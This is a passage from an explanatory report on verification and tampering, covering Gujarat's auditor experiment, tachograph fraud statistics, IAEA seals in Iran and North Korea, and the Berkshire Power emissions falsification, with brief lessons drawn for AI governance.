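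The key-region result also rests on a very small sample of 190 monthly observations, probably from only about seven plants. The 95% range for the satellite readings runs from a fall of about 19% to a rise of 20%. For the monitors, it runs from a fall of 4% to a fall of 98%. With so few plants, even these ranges may be too narrow. The result is a good reason to inspect plants in the key regions, but it can't establish how much pollution they hid or which plants hid it.

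Many of these plants openly reported violations. After the deadline, hourly readings in the key regions were within the new limit only about half the time. The researchers conclude that manipulation was far from universal. Other satellite research suggests that much of China's clean-up was real. *India Is Overtaking China as the World's Largest Emitter* estimates that by 2015 China was removing about 80% of the sulphur dioxide its coal would otherwise have released.

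Emissions reports also commonly disagree with satellite data where nobody has alleged fraud. *Evolution of SO2 and NOx Emissions from Several Large Combustion Plants* compares European plants' reports for 2005–2015 with satellite readings. At several plants in Greece, Poland, Romania and Spain, reported emissions fell more steeply than the satellite data. The time of day the satellite passes overhead and pollution from other sources can both affect the comparison.

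Outsiders can make such comparisons only if the regulator publishes the plants' data. Karplus said in MIT Technology Review's *Smog patrol* that China's decision to share the data was "a sign of real progress in environmental management". But only 35 of the 256 plants were isolated enough for this method, and a margin of nearly 20 percentage points is far too wide to reveal a monitor that reads 3% low.

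### Auditors whom the plant did not choose

A verifier can also have someone take a second measurement, but the result may be worthless if the operator chooses and pays that person, as American power plants commonly do for their accuracy tests. The Indian state of Gujarat had the same arrangement for environmental audits, and a large experiment there measured what happened when the regulator changed it.

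Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit. The auditor visits three times a year and measures pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gas. An auditor could lose his certificate for false reports and could work for the same factory for only three years in a row. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile factory. Some auditors probably skipped measurements and made up the results.

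Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system. The sample was all 473 plants subject to these audits around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
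- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges', and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at plants under the old system, so that the researchers could compare the two groups. Auditors under the old system had reported 7% of plants above the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors had reported 73% of plants just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the colleges found 19% in that range. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, which is hard to explain unless auditors were writing down a safe number without measuring.

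Across all pollutants, the colleges found 56% of readings within the limit under the old system, while auditors reported about 85%. The difference of 29 percentage points is the study's estimate of false reports of compliance. Under the new system, the difference fell to about 5 points, a reduction of roughly 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one. This suggests that the drop came from the change in incentives and not just from recruiting more honest auditors.

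Plants also polluted less once their audits became more accurate. About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than plants in the old one. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary.) Most of the reduction was in wastewater, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The reduction was also concentrated in the dirtiest plants, which could expect the heaviest penalties, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator did punish violations, and in the year before the experiment it cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants.

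The size of the effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they thought the extreme readings were genuine because the same plants had long records of violations. The researchers also did not choose plants for repeat measurements under the old system entirely at random. They gave priority to those whose auditors also worked under the new system, so the 29-point figure may not apply to every auditor in Gujarat.

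The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't establish which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests the payments had their own effect, but the researchers did not vary them at random. They also expected the changes to work better together. For instance, a plant that can still choose its auditor will look for a lenient one, even if the fee comes from a common pool. An AI regulator that copied only the common pool would leave developers free to seek out lenient auditors too.

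### Why tampering figures are not rates

Published figures for tachograph tampering differ enormously:

| Check | Vehicles with manipulation found |
|---|---|
| Targeted police checks of foreign trucks in Britain, early 2010 | 30% |
| Dutch part of a joint check with Belgium and Luxembourg | 10 of 33 (30%) |
| Belgium, May 2017 | 25% |
| Targeted Dutch inspections, 2017 | About 1 in 6 |
| Dutch province of Zeeland, October 2017 | 11 of 222 (5%) |
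| European mass checks, February 2021 | 796 of 329,429 trucks and buses (0.2%) |

The British figure comes from Commercial Motor, and most of the others from ILT's *Fraude met tachografen staat handhaving rij- en rusttijden in de weg*, a report from December 2018. ILT sums up its own experience as manipulation in 5–30% of trucks. None of these numbers is the share of all trucks on the road that have been tampered with. Each depends on two other things as well:

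share found = share of stopped trucks with tampering × share of that tampering inspectors detect.

Inspectors raise the first factor when they choose suspicious trucks. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2017), a set of written answers to members of the lower house of parliament, the Dutch infrastructure minister said that because inspectors had targeted the vehicles, the one-in-six figure did not show the total extent of manipulation. Small samples also make estimates imprecise. Even if inspectors had chosen the 33 trucks at random, ten cases would have been consistent with a true share anywhere from about 17% to 47%.

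The second factor changes with what inspectors know. In trans.info's *Authorities in Netherlands calculate annual losses caused by tachograph manipulation*, ILT inspector Bert van Voorthuizen compares the work to hide and seek. When inspectors discover the latest method, the share of successful checks rises towards 30%. When the share then drops, they conclude that somebody has invented a new method. Anybody who read only the statistics might see the drop as an improvement.

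Suppose that 10% of all trucks have been tampered with, but 40% of those that inspectors choose to stop. If inspectors detect half of the tampering, they will find it in 20% of stops. If a new device halves the share they detect, they will find it in 10% of stops. If they then start stopping trucks at random, they will find it in 2.5% of stops, even though the amount of tampering has not changed.

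ILT inspectors could easily find magnets and borrowed driver cards, but a criminal investigation in 2017 and 2018 found tachographs with altered circuit boards and software, which inspectors could barely detect at the roadside, if at all. ILT was also finding fewer violations of the driving-hours rules and suggested that undetected fraud might be the reason.

Mass checks have the opposite bias from targeted ones. ROADPOL (2021), a network of European traffic police forces, reported the 796 cases from a week in which officers also looked for speeding, unfastened seat belts, badly secured loads and drunk drivers. They had little time to examine each tachograph closely, so the 0.2% is almost certainly too low. ROADPOL concluded that manipulation was rising, because a similar operation in October 2020 had found 321 cases in 206,304 trucks. But the number could also have grown because different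 countries took part or officers had learned what to look for.

### What random inspection would add

An inspectorate could remove the first source of error by choosing trucks at random. If it examined 1,000 trucks closely and found tampering in 50, it could estimate that inspectors can find tampering in about 5% of all trucks, give or take 1.4 percentage points. Repeating this each year with the same methods would show whether the problem was growing. The Gujarat estimate of false reporting is more informative than the tachograph figures because the colleges did not select plants on suspicion, though their sample was not fully random.

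Random inspection catches fewer offenders than targeted inspection for the same effort. A hundred targeted Dutch stops might find 17 cases, compared with five for a hundred random ones. Examining a tachograph closely can also mean taking it to a workshop. An inspectorate could keep most stops targeted and set aside a small share for the random sample. This would also give companies that never look suspicious some chance of being caught.

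A random sample can't correct for manipulation methods that inspectors don't recognise. Officials could test inspectors by sending through manipulated trucks and counting how many they missed, but this would cover only methods the officials already knew. Outside evidence can help with unknown methods. ILT began a small project in 2019 to compare tachograph data with other information about the haulier, and the British already check sampled journeys against camera records. If officials chose those journeys at random and published the share that conflicted with the cameras, they would have an estimate that didn't depend on recognising the latest device. The estimate would still miss borrowed driver cards, because the cameras identify the truck, not the driver.

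## Sealing equipment when the operator can refuse: IAEA safeguards

The IAEA can enter a nuclear facility only if the state lets it in, whereas Dutch and British inspectors can stop a truck without its owner's consent. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1970, states without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and to let the agency check their nuclear material. The promise is legally binding, but if a state breaks it, the agency can do little except report this to its member states and the UN Security Council. North Korea and Iran have both openly removed the agency's equipment, and their cases show how useful a record is once the operator stops cooperating.

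States also have a say in what the agency installs. Richter explains in *Containment and Surveillance* that, under the agreement covering the European Union's non-nuclear states, the agency may apply seals and set up cameras only where its detailed arrangements with the state provide for them. The operator of a sealed facility therefore includes both the plant staff who work around the seal every day and the government that decides whether inspectors may return to check it.

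### What an intact seal proves

The wire on an IAEA seal is easy to cut, so the seal can't keep anyone out. A broken seal only leaves evidence for inspectors to find on their next visit. *Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises*, Weichselbraun's anthropological study based on fieldwork at the agency, quotes an inspector who called the seal a "sleeping inspector", after the speed bumps that some people call sleeping policemen. The comparison is inexact, because a speed bump damages the car of a driver who ignores it.

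The agency needs that evidence because its inspectors are rarely on site. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, an average of two to three at each.

*Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey* (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015) points out that an intact seal on a lid can't show whether somebody went in through the side of the container. So the container has to show damage too. The IAEA paints its equipment cabinets with a powder coating that makes repairs easier to see, and some of its cameras have anodised aluminium housings, where a cut exposes a visibly different layer of metal. But ordinary work in a nuclear plant also scratches equipment, so inspectors have to decide whether a mark is a sign of tampering.

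Inspectors also can't use seals to monitor a building they don't know exists. The crisis over Iran's nuclear programme began in 2002, when satellite images revealed two facilities that Iran was building without telling the IAEA. Iran maintains that it was not yet required to report them.

### From the metal cap to the electronic seal

The agency's traditional seal is a copper and brass button about three-quarters of an inch across. It descends from a US tax authority seal that the agency had adopted by late 1966. Each has a cap with a serial number and a base with two holes. Before a seal leaves the agency's laboratory near Vienna, a technician drips hot solder inside the cap and scratches it by hand as it sets. No two sets of scratches should be alike, and technicians photograph them to recognise the seal later.

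To apply the seal, an inspector threads wire around an object such as the handle of a vault door and through the two holes. She ties at least three square knots, snaps on the cap to hide them, and writes down the serial number and location. The seal may stay there for up to three years. On a later visit she checks the wire and the door, cuts the wire, and takes the seal back to Vienna, where technicians cut it open and compare the scratches with the photograph. According to Weichselbraun, the metal costs about $3, but all this handling can bring the total to $40.

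Nobody can confirm that the seal is genuine until it reaches Vienna, after the inspector has left the country. The agency has therefore designed a replacement that inspectors can check on the spot. The IAEA says the new seal is made of aluminium and polycarbonate, with unique patterns etched into its parts. Inspectors photograph the patterns when they apply the seal, and on the next visit they use a handheld reader to help compare the patterns with the photographs. The reader also logs who checked the seal, where and when, which inspectors used to write down by hand. The agency planned to use the new seal more widely from 2023, but the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) still describes a gradual replacement.

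The COBRA seal is a fibre-optic loop that inspectors photograph. Closing its body cuts some of the fibres at random, which gives each seal a unique pattern of light. The IAEA's *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7* reports that the agency typically puts a COBRA seal and a metal cap on the same item, so anyone trying to get in undetected would have to defeat both.

An electronic seal sends a pulse of light through its fibre loop at short intervals and records the date, time and duration of every opening in encrypted memory. Inspectors can compare these records with what the plant declared for that day, whereas a broken metal cap shows only that somebody opened the container at some point in the past year or two. They can also read the electronic seal remotely and link it to a camera. By mid-2025 the IAEA had installed its newest electronic model in eight facilities in four states.

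The IAEA verified 27,900 seals in 2021. Another IAEA account gives a figure of over 17,000 for passive seals, which have no electronics, that year. The agency had more than 1,400 surveillance cameras around 2016. It reports that its electronic seals, cameras and other unattended systems were available more than 99.9% of the time in the year to June 2025. This figure measures technical failures, so it does not show how much the agency can see in a country that has removed the equipment.

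### How seals, cameras and accounting support one another

The agency's main method is material accounting. Inspectors count, weigh and sample nuclear material and compare the results with the operator's books. If they seal a container after measuring it and the seal is still intact a year later, they can rely on the old result instead of measuring again. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge, meaning unbroken evidence that nothing has changed since the last verification.

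Accounting is weakest in large plants, because a small error in measuring a large quantity can hide a dangerous amount. Japan's Rokkasho plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, can process eight tonnes of plutonium a year. A 1% measurement error would be 80 kg, ten times the 8 kg that the agency considers enough for a weapon. Seals and cameras help by showing whether anyone moved material by an undeclared route.

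Seals matter even more where nobody can measure the material again. Plants put used fuel into thick-walled casks that may stay closed for decades, so the IAEA has to rely on evidence that the casks stayed shut. It approved a plan to use two systems at once for this at a cask store in Brazil.

Cameras take still pictures at intervals from one second to ten minutes or more. Long intervals are enough in a store where casks can only be moved by crane, because moving one takes longer than the gap between pictures. At one picture every ten minutes, a camera takes 12,960 in 90 days. Richter reports that keeping only the pictures that show movement can reduce the number by a factor of up to 20, which would leave an inspector as few as about 650 to examine.

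Camera images don't show whether a cask is full, so the agency also installs radiation detectors. If a detector registers a sudden rise in radiation, the inspector can look at the picture from that moment to see what moved. Some systems send their data to Vienna. These transmissions have helped the agency maintain continuity of knowledge in Ukraine, where the war has made it harder for inspectors to reach some facilities. Remote monitoring can therefore replace some visits, provided the state leaves the equipment running.

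### What the agency lets operators do

Inspectors can't be present every time a plant moves a sealed cask, so the agency lets plant staff attach or detach some electronic seals. Inspectors later compare the seals' logs with the activities the plant declared. In some places, staff seal casks of used fuel in front of a camera linked to the seal.

According to *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators*, from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, an operator may apply seals or remove them, but not both. This is probably so that an inspector handles each seal at least once. The inspector either examines and removes a seal that the operator's staff applied, or applies a seal that staff later remove and so knows what was inside the container. If staff could do both, they could open the container between two visits and present inspectors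 with a seal that only staff had handled.

Sweden's planned underground store for used fuel shows how much inspector time this rule could require. One plant would seal casks about once a day for several decades, and staff at the store would have to check and remove the seals. The agency could let the operator handle the seals at one site, but it would need an inspector at the other almost permanently. The Sandia researchers want to develop a seal that an operator could apply, check and remove with the agency's approval. A mistake would be hard to correct, because inspectors could not examine the fuel again once it was underground.

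The agency also shares some equipment with national authorities, which supply cameras and help to maintain them. It then has to make sure that they have not altered the data. Richter's solution is to protect the data at its source. The sensor and the electronics that record its signal sit together in a sealed housing that only agency staff may open. The electronics authenticate each reading before it leaves the housing, so the agency can detect any later change. The data can then pass through ordinary computers, which local contractors can repair without being able to change the record unnoticed. The housing also keeps a copy of the data, so a failure elsewhere doesn't leave a gap in the record.

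This does not work as well for radiation detectors, which usually have to be some distance from their electronics. The signal travels between them unauthenticated, as it did in tachographs before manufacturers encrypted the sensor's signal. The agency has to protect the detector, the cable and the electronics separately.

Plant operators also have legitimate objections. The IAEA may want remote access to its equipment to update software or fix faults, but an intruder could also use any such connection to get in.

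### Whether somebody could defeat a seal unnoticed

Johnston's team at Los Alamos spent years testing whether it could open seals and restore them without leaving a trace. It usually succeeded, often quickly and with simple tools. Its results are a good reason not to assume that a seal works because it looks secure. They do not establish how the agency's metal cap would perform, because few commercial seals have hidden scratches that a laboratory examines afterwards.

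The agency's technicians told Weichselbraun that the metal cap was "robust" because nobody had defeated it. Johnston's answer to this argument is that "defeated seals are never detected". The technicians would have recorded a perfectly copied seal as intact, so the agency would expect a clean record whether the seal was excellent or a state had learned to copy it. The age of the design makes this more worrying. The agency has used the metal cap since the 1960s, but specialists normally retire a seal after a few years because they assume somebody will eventually work out how to defeat it.

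Johnston later led a similar team at Argonne National Laboratory. The team argued that the procedures for using a seal matter at least as much as the seal itself. A modest seal can provide excellent security if storage, records, training and inspection are good. If inspectors naively trust a seal because it is sophisticated, it can be worse than having none.

The agency's practice partly follows this advice. It tracks each seal from manufacture to examination, and it requires an outside analysis of weaknesses before it approves new electronic equipment. An Australian team carried out this analysis for one of the agency's camera modules. The IAEA also says its new field-verifiable seal is more secure than the old one. These precautions are sensible, but an outsider can't judge how well they work without the test results, and publishing those in full could help someone defeat the seals.

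### Accident or message

Most damaged seals have an ordinary explanation. When a seal comes back to Vienna in poor condition, technicians give it a code for the type and severity of the problem. A badly tied knot may be only a minor mistake by the inspector, and the technicians can still verify the seal. If they find a slip knot inside, the seal could have been opened without leaving a sign, so they mark it "unverified".

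The inspector then checks what the seal was protecting. If it closed a box of inspection equipment overnight, resetting the equipment's databases may be enough. If it was on nuclear material, the response depends on the amount. Weichselbraun gives the usual threshold as a tenth of a "significant quantity", the agency's term for roughly the amount needed for a weapon. For plutonium this would be 0.8 kg. Inspectors don't worry about a broken seal on less than the threshold amount. If there is more, they look at camera footage, ask the plant whether somebody hit the seal with a piece of machinery, and may have to return urgently to measure everything again.

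An inspector told Weichselbraun that in such cases "everyone's trying to come up with a credible story". This is a reasonable way to handle accidents, since most plants don't want to divert anything. It is also risky, because both the plant and an inspector who wants to close the file would like an innocent explanation. The new measurement is the best protection against this, because it doesn't depend on anyone's account of what happened.

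When a state announces that it will break a seal, technicians don't need to do any of this analysis. Diplomats from member states on the agency's Board of Governors then decide what the government meant and how to respond.

Iran removed seals three times between 2004 and 2006, and the response did not depend on how much information the IAEA lost. In mid-2004 Iran took seals off centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The agency reported that without the seals its monitoring could not be considered effective, but there was little public reaction. A history of the dispute co-written by the agency's former head of safeguards lists the decision to restart work on centrifuges in its timeline, but not the removal of the seals.

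In November 2004 Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend uranium conversion and enrichment during talks, and voluntarily accepted seals on the equipment. On 1 August 2005 it told the IAEA that it would resume conversion, complaining of the Europeans' "broken promises". Iranian workers had removed the remaining seals at the Isfahan plant by 10 August. The IAEA continued to monitor the plant, and a spokeswoman said it had simply gone from watching a frozen facility to an active one. Yet the IAEA's Board held an emergency meeting that month, and in September it found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement for the first time.

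Weichselbraun attributes the difference to the agreement with the Europeans. In 2004 a broken seal inconvenienced inspectors, but by 2005 it also signaled that Iran was abandoning the negotiations. Other things had changed as well. Iran had elected a conservative president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, and was restarting a plant rather than testing a few machines. Still, the comparison is good evidence that governments do not respond to a breach in proportion to the damage it does to the record.

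### North Korea: 2002 and 2009

North Korea froze its plutonium facilities at Yongbyon in 1994 under an agreement with the United States, and the IAEA monitored them with seals and cameras. In December 2002 the government cut the seals, disabled the cameras and ordered the inspectors to leave, which they did by the end of the month. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was withdrawing from the NPT.

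The agency knew exactly what it could no longer monitor, including about 8,000 used fuel rods from which North Korea could extract plutonium, but it no longer knew where the rods were or what anyone was doing with them. The Board referred the matter to the Security Council in February 2003. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

In 2007 North Korea agreed to shut Yongbyon down again, and inspectors returned and put new seals on the equipment. In April 2009 the government had the seals and cameras removed and expelled the inspectors a second time. It tested another weapon the following month. According to Georgia Tech, North Korea restarted work on uranium enrichment and plutonium production within a few years, and outsiders now depend on satellite images, airborne radioactive particles and seismic readings. These methods can detect a large explosion or a new building,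 but they cannot replace a count of fuel rods.

### Iran: from broken seals to missing cameras

On 10 January 2006 Iran removed seals from its enrichment facility at Natanz and resumed work there. The IAEA Board referred Iran to the Security Council on 4 February. The Board's resolution cited a lack of confidence in Iran's intentions, but acknowledged that the confidence-building steps it called for were voluntary. The agency could still inspect the declared facilities and measure the uranium in them.

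In a 2015 agreement with the United States and other powers, Iran accepted limits on enrichment and closer monitoring. The United States withdrew in 2018, and in February 2021 Iran ended the additional monitoring. It let cameras in its centrifuge workshops keep recording, but it withheld the recordings and said it would hand them over only if the parties restored the agreement.

In June 2021, an attack that Iran blamed on Israel hit a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, destroying one of the IAEA's four cameras there and badly damaging another. Iran removed all four, and when it later showed them to inspectors, the recording unit from the destroyed camera was missing. The agency had no independent copy of that unit's recordings. In December, Iran agreed to let the agency install replacement cameras. The attack gave Iran a plausible explanation for the gap in the record, much as lightning gave South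 African households a plausible explanation for damaged electricity meters.

In June 2022 the IAEA's Board criticised Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites, and Iran removed 27 more cameras. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, warned that the agency would lose continuity of knowledge in three or four weeks unless the cameras were restored. Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Affirms Reinstalling Surveillance Cameras in Iran* reports that the agency later began putting cameras back at several sites after a new deal, though its spokesman did not say how many.

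New cameras could not record what had happened while the old ones were missing. Iran might have built a hundred centrifuges or several thousand in that time, and could have stored some elsewhere. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) states that the agency can provide no information on Iran's current stock of centrifuges because it has had no access to the workshops since February 2021.

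The agency kept a much better record of the uranium itself, because inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants. In April 2021 they confirmed that Iran had begun enriching uranium to 60% uranium-235, much closer to the 90% that weapons typically require. They continued to measure the growing stock until June 2025. The rest of the monitoring system therefore stayed useful after one part was lost, but that loss left the agency unable to judge how quickly Iran could enrich uranium at a secret site.

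### After the strikes of June 2025

Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks started, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw its inspectors for safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The agency replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

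Inspectors regained some access that autumn. In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on steps to resume inspections. Grossi told the Board that by 19 November inspectors had visited many of the facilities that the attacks had missed, but none of those they had hit. The next day the Board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium stock, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

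In February 2026 the agency saw in satellite images that vehicles were regularly visiting the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. The images could not show what the vehicles were carrying. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels. Iran replied that the tunnels had been illegally attacked, and it had already argued that normal safeguards were legally untenable and impracticable in such conditions. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and inspections stopped once more.

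In its report of 4 June 2026, the IAEA separated what it knew from what it did not:

| Subject | What the agency could establish |
|---|---|
| Bushehr nuclear power plant | Inspected on 1–3 June 2026 |
| Uranium enriched up to 60% | 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025; present amount and location unknown |
| All enriched uranium | About 9,875 kg on 13 June 2025; present amount and location unknown |
| Newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan | Precise location unknown |
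| Visible damage to buildings | Partly known from satellite images |

The agency had verified 432.9 kg of the most highly enriched uranium and estimated the remaining 8 kg, using Iran's statements and the plants' operating records. It counts 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as one significant quantity, so the stock is equivalent to

440.9 × 0.60 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6 significant quantities.

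This is the basis for the common statement that Iran had enough for about ten weapons if it enriched the uranium further.

Even if inspectors regained access, they might not be able to determine what happened to the uranium. If they entered the tunnels and found 400 kg, the missing 41 kg would contain just under 25 kg of uranium-235, or about one weapon's worth. A shortage of that size would be strong evidence of diversion in an ordinary plant, but here Iran could say that the bombing had destroyed or buried the material, and this might be true.

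*Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge to Draw Safeguards Conclusions* (2014) lists the time since the last measurement as one factor in how confident the agency can be in its conclusions. By November 2026, about seventeen months had passed since the last measurement at the damaged sites. Inspectors had returned to Bushehr in September, and that month the Board had referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. In a new report, described in Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*, the agency proposed that inspectors return gradually. It still could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material.

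La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that on 15 November Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged sites until Iran's conditions were met and the war had definitively ended. He suspected that the request for inspections was meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. His objection has some basis, because an inspector's report on a bombed site could help whoever bombed it. But if Iran had moved the uranium, the objection would also help it hide that.

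Grossi told the Security Council on 28 October that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild any of the damaged facilities since June 2025. This is mildly reassuring about those buildings but much weaker evidence about the uranium, which Iran could have moved without repairing anything.

### Did the seals work?

One argument for the seals is that foreign governments learned of the breaches in 2002, 2005, 2006 and 2009 within days. North Korea and Iran could not break the seals and still appear to comply, so they had to either leave the equipment alone or defy the agency in public. Both chose defiance, but other states may have kept their promises partly because they could not cheat in secret.

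Critics can answer that foreign governments knew about North Korea's breach for almost four years before its first nuclear test and failed to prevent the test. After Iran's referral in 2006, the Security Council passed several resolutions requiring it to suspend enrichment. Iran nevertheless became the only NPT state without nuclear weapons to produce and accumulate uranium enriched up to 60%, according to the IAEA. Pressure from the Security Council probably helped to bring about the 2015 agreement, which restricted Iran's programme, but that agreement came nine years after the referral and its restrictions lasted only several years.

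The seals' defenders are right that in the known cases the seals worked as intended, though nobody can count the cases in which a state defeated a seal without leaving a sign. But working seals were not enough, as the critics say. A visible breach gives other governments a warning and some time to respond, and the outcome depends on whether they can agree on a response. The same would be true of an agreement between states to limit AI training.

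The seals and inspections also let the agency measure Iran's uranium until just before the attacks, so negotiators know they have to ask about 440.9 kg of it. They have no comparable figure for centrifuges because Iran had closed the centrifuge workshops to inspectors four years earlier.

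## Finding who ordered the tampering and making it unprofitable

When Iran removed IAEA seals, other governments knew whom to hold responsible. But a regulator that finds a false record inside a company may learn only which driver or technician touched the equipment, and that person may have been following orders. Punishing him will do little to prevent the next case if his managers keep their jobs and the company keeps the profit. The Berkshire Power case shows how such orders work, and the firm that managed the plant admitted the facts in court.

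### How Berkshire Power's managers falsified its emissions

Berkshire Power Company owned a gas-fired plant in Agawam, Massachusetts. It hired Power Plant Management Services (PPMS) to manage the plant, and a contractor, Wood Group, employed the people who ran it day to day. PPMS's general manager on site had supervised the plant's construction in the 1990s. The *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016) from FERC, which regulates American wholesale electricity markets, notes that staff saw him as the ultimate decision-maker, although his employment documents limited his authority. He also answered to EPA and the state for the plant's emissions reports.

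In *United States of America v. Berkshire Power Company, LLC* (2016), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts charged that from January 2009 staff regularly set two of the plant's monitors to read slightly low, on the general manager's orders. One measured nitrogen oxides, which the plant's permit limited. The other measured oxygen, which shows how much surplus air has diluted the exhaust, so a false oxygen reading also distorts the calculated pollution. In *Former Berkshire Power Manager Sentenced For Conspiring to Tamper*, the same office dates the start of the tampering to 2008.

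The nitrogen oxide monitor read about 0.5 parts per million too low. That would make almost no difference at a coal plant whose exhaust contained 200 ppm of sulphur dioxide, but a modern gas plant may emit only a few parts per million of nitrogen oxides.

The managers wanted to avoid repairs. The catalysts that clean the plant's exhaust had become clogged, and one had come loose from its mounting, so some of the gas flowed past it. Repairs would have stopped the plant from selling power for a while. Running at lower power would have kept it within its limits, but would also have reduced sales. Until June 2010, an agreement with ISO New England, the regional grid operator, also paid the plant up to $26 million a year, mainly for being available to generate. Time spent on repairs could reduce that payment.

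By the spring of 2010, the equipment had deteriorated so much that even the falsified readings sometimes approached or exceeded the hourly limit. In May, staff cut the plant's output at least once for this reason. The general manager and Fred Baker, the operations and maintenance manager, then told staff to lower the readings further.

### Why the tests missed it

The original bias was small and constant, and it set off no alarms. The later adjustments were large enough to cause warnings, so staff sometimes removed the excess for the daily calibration and put it back afterwards.

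The plant could cheat on the annual accuracy test because it knew when the testers were coming, even though an outside company performed the test under the supervision of state officials. In July 2009 Baker had the instrument technician, Scott Paterson, return the monitors to their correct settings. The monitors passed, the plant sent the result to EPA, and Paterson then restored the bias. The same thing happened in 2010. The tester may have done everything properly and still certified monitors at settings that the plant did not use on ordinary days. An unannounced visit would have been much more likely to find the bias, as would a record of the monitors' settings that the plant could not edit.

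It is not clear who first exposed the tampering. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Western Massachusetts Power Plant Owner and Management Companies Agree to Plead* (2016), Wood Group "spearheaded the disclosure" to federal and state environmental regulators. The announcement mentions no tip from an employee. The tip mentioned in Utility Dive is one that prosecutors gave FERC after emissions investigators found evidence of a second fraud.

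In the second fraud, the plant carried out repairs while telling the grid operator, ISO New England, that it was available. Control-room staff had a standing order to accept any request for power during a repair, and the plant would later claim that something had gone wrong during start-up. FERC used control-room logs, recorded telephone calls, invoices, internal messages and testimony to identify at least 16 unreported outages between January 2008 and March 2011, one of which lasted 86 hours. Most of these records existed for other purposes, and the managers had not made them all agree with the false reports.

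As early as March 2009, Wood Group's new plant manager told the general manager that lying to the grid operator was illegal, and instructed his own staff not to do it. The general manager secretly overrode him. The plant manager's notes record that the general manager proposed a "white lie" and was unhappy that the plant manager had asked an outside specialist about it. PPMS's top management received these notes but left the general manager in charge of dealings with the grid operator for another two years. The plant manager had objected to the false availability reports, not the emissions monitor, but an outside investigation at that point might well have uncovered both frauds.

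### What the companies and the employees paid

The general manager lost his duties in March 2011, after evidence of environmental violations emerged. He died in December 2012, more than two years before prosecutors charged Baker and Paterson. The companies' payments were as follows:

| Company | Payment | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Berkshire Power | Criminal fine | $2.75 million |
| Berkshire Power | Programme to replace polluting wood stoves | $750,000 |
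| PPMS | Criminal fine | $500,000 |
| PPMS | Wood-stove programme | $250,000 |
| Berkshire Power and PPMS | Civil penalty to FERC | $2 million |
| Berkshire Power | Return of payments for availability, before interest | $1,012,563 |
| Berkshire Power | Penalty for breaking grid reliability rules | $30,000 |
| EthosEnergy (formerly Wood Group) | State penalty and payment for car chargers | $1.3 million |

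These add up to about $8.6 million, but the sum could have been higher. PPMS was fined $500,000. According to its plea agreement (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2016), the maximum fine for each of the 12 counts was $500,000 or twice the gain or loss, whichever was greater, which comes to at least $6 million in total.

Baker faced up to five years in prison, according to ENR, an engineering news magazine. A judge gave him 30 months of probation and a $5,000 fine. Paterson got one year of probation. The prosecutors' announcement, *Former Berkshire Power Technician Sentenced for Conspiring to Tamper*, says he acted "at the direction of senior managers".

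Other courts have been harsher. Fishermen's News (2014) reports that a judge in Alaska sent two former Westward Seafoods employees to prison, for 70 and 45 days, for tampering with pollution monitoring equipment. They were an assistant chief engineer and a powerhouse supervisor, so in this case too those imprisoned were plant staff, not executives.

### Orders from above

Many companies want accurate recorders to protect them from their own staff. For example, a haulage company doesn't want its drivers to claim pay for hours they didn't work. It can keep drivers away from the recorders, read the logs and dismiss anyone who cheats. The company is then the verifier, and its managers have a strong incentive to find tampering.

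None of this helps when the managers want the record to be false. Berkshire's general manager could give orders to the people who were allowed to adjust the monitors, so passwords would not have stopped him, and a log that only he reviewed would have been useless. To constrain management, a recorder must send its evidence to someone management can't give orders to. Likewise, an AI developer's internal security may stop a rogue engineer but not the executives who control it.

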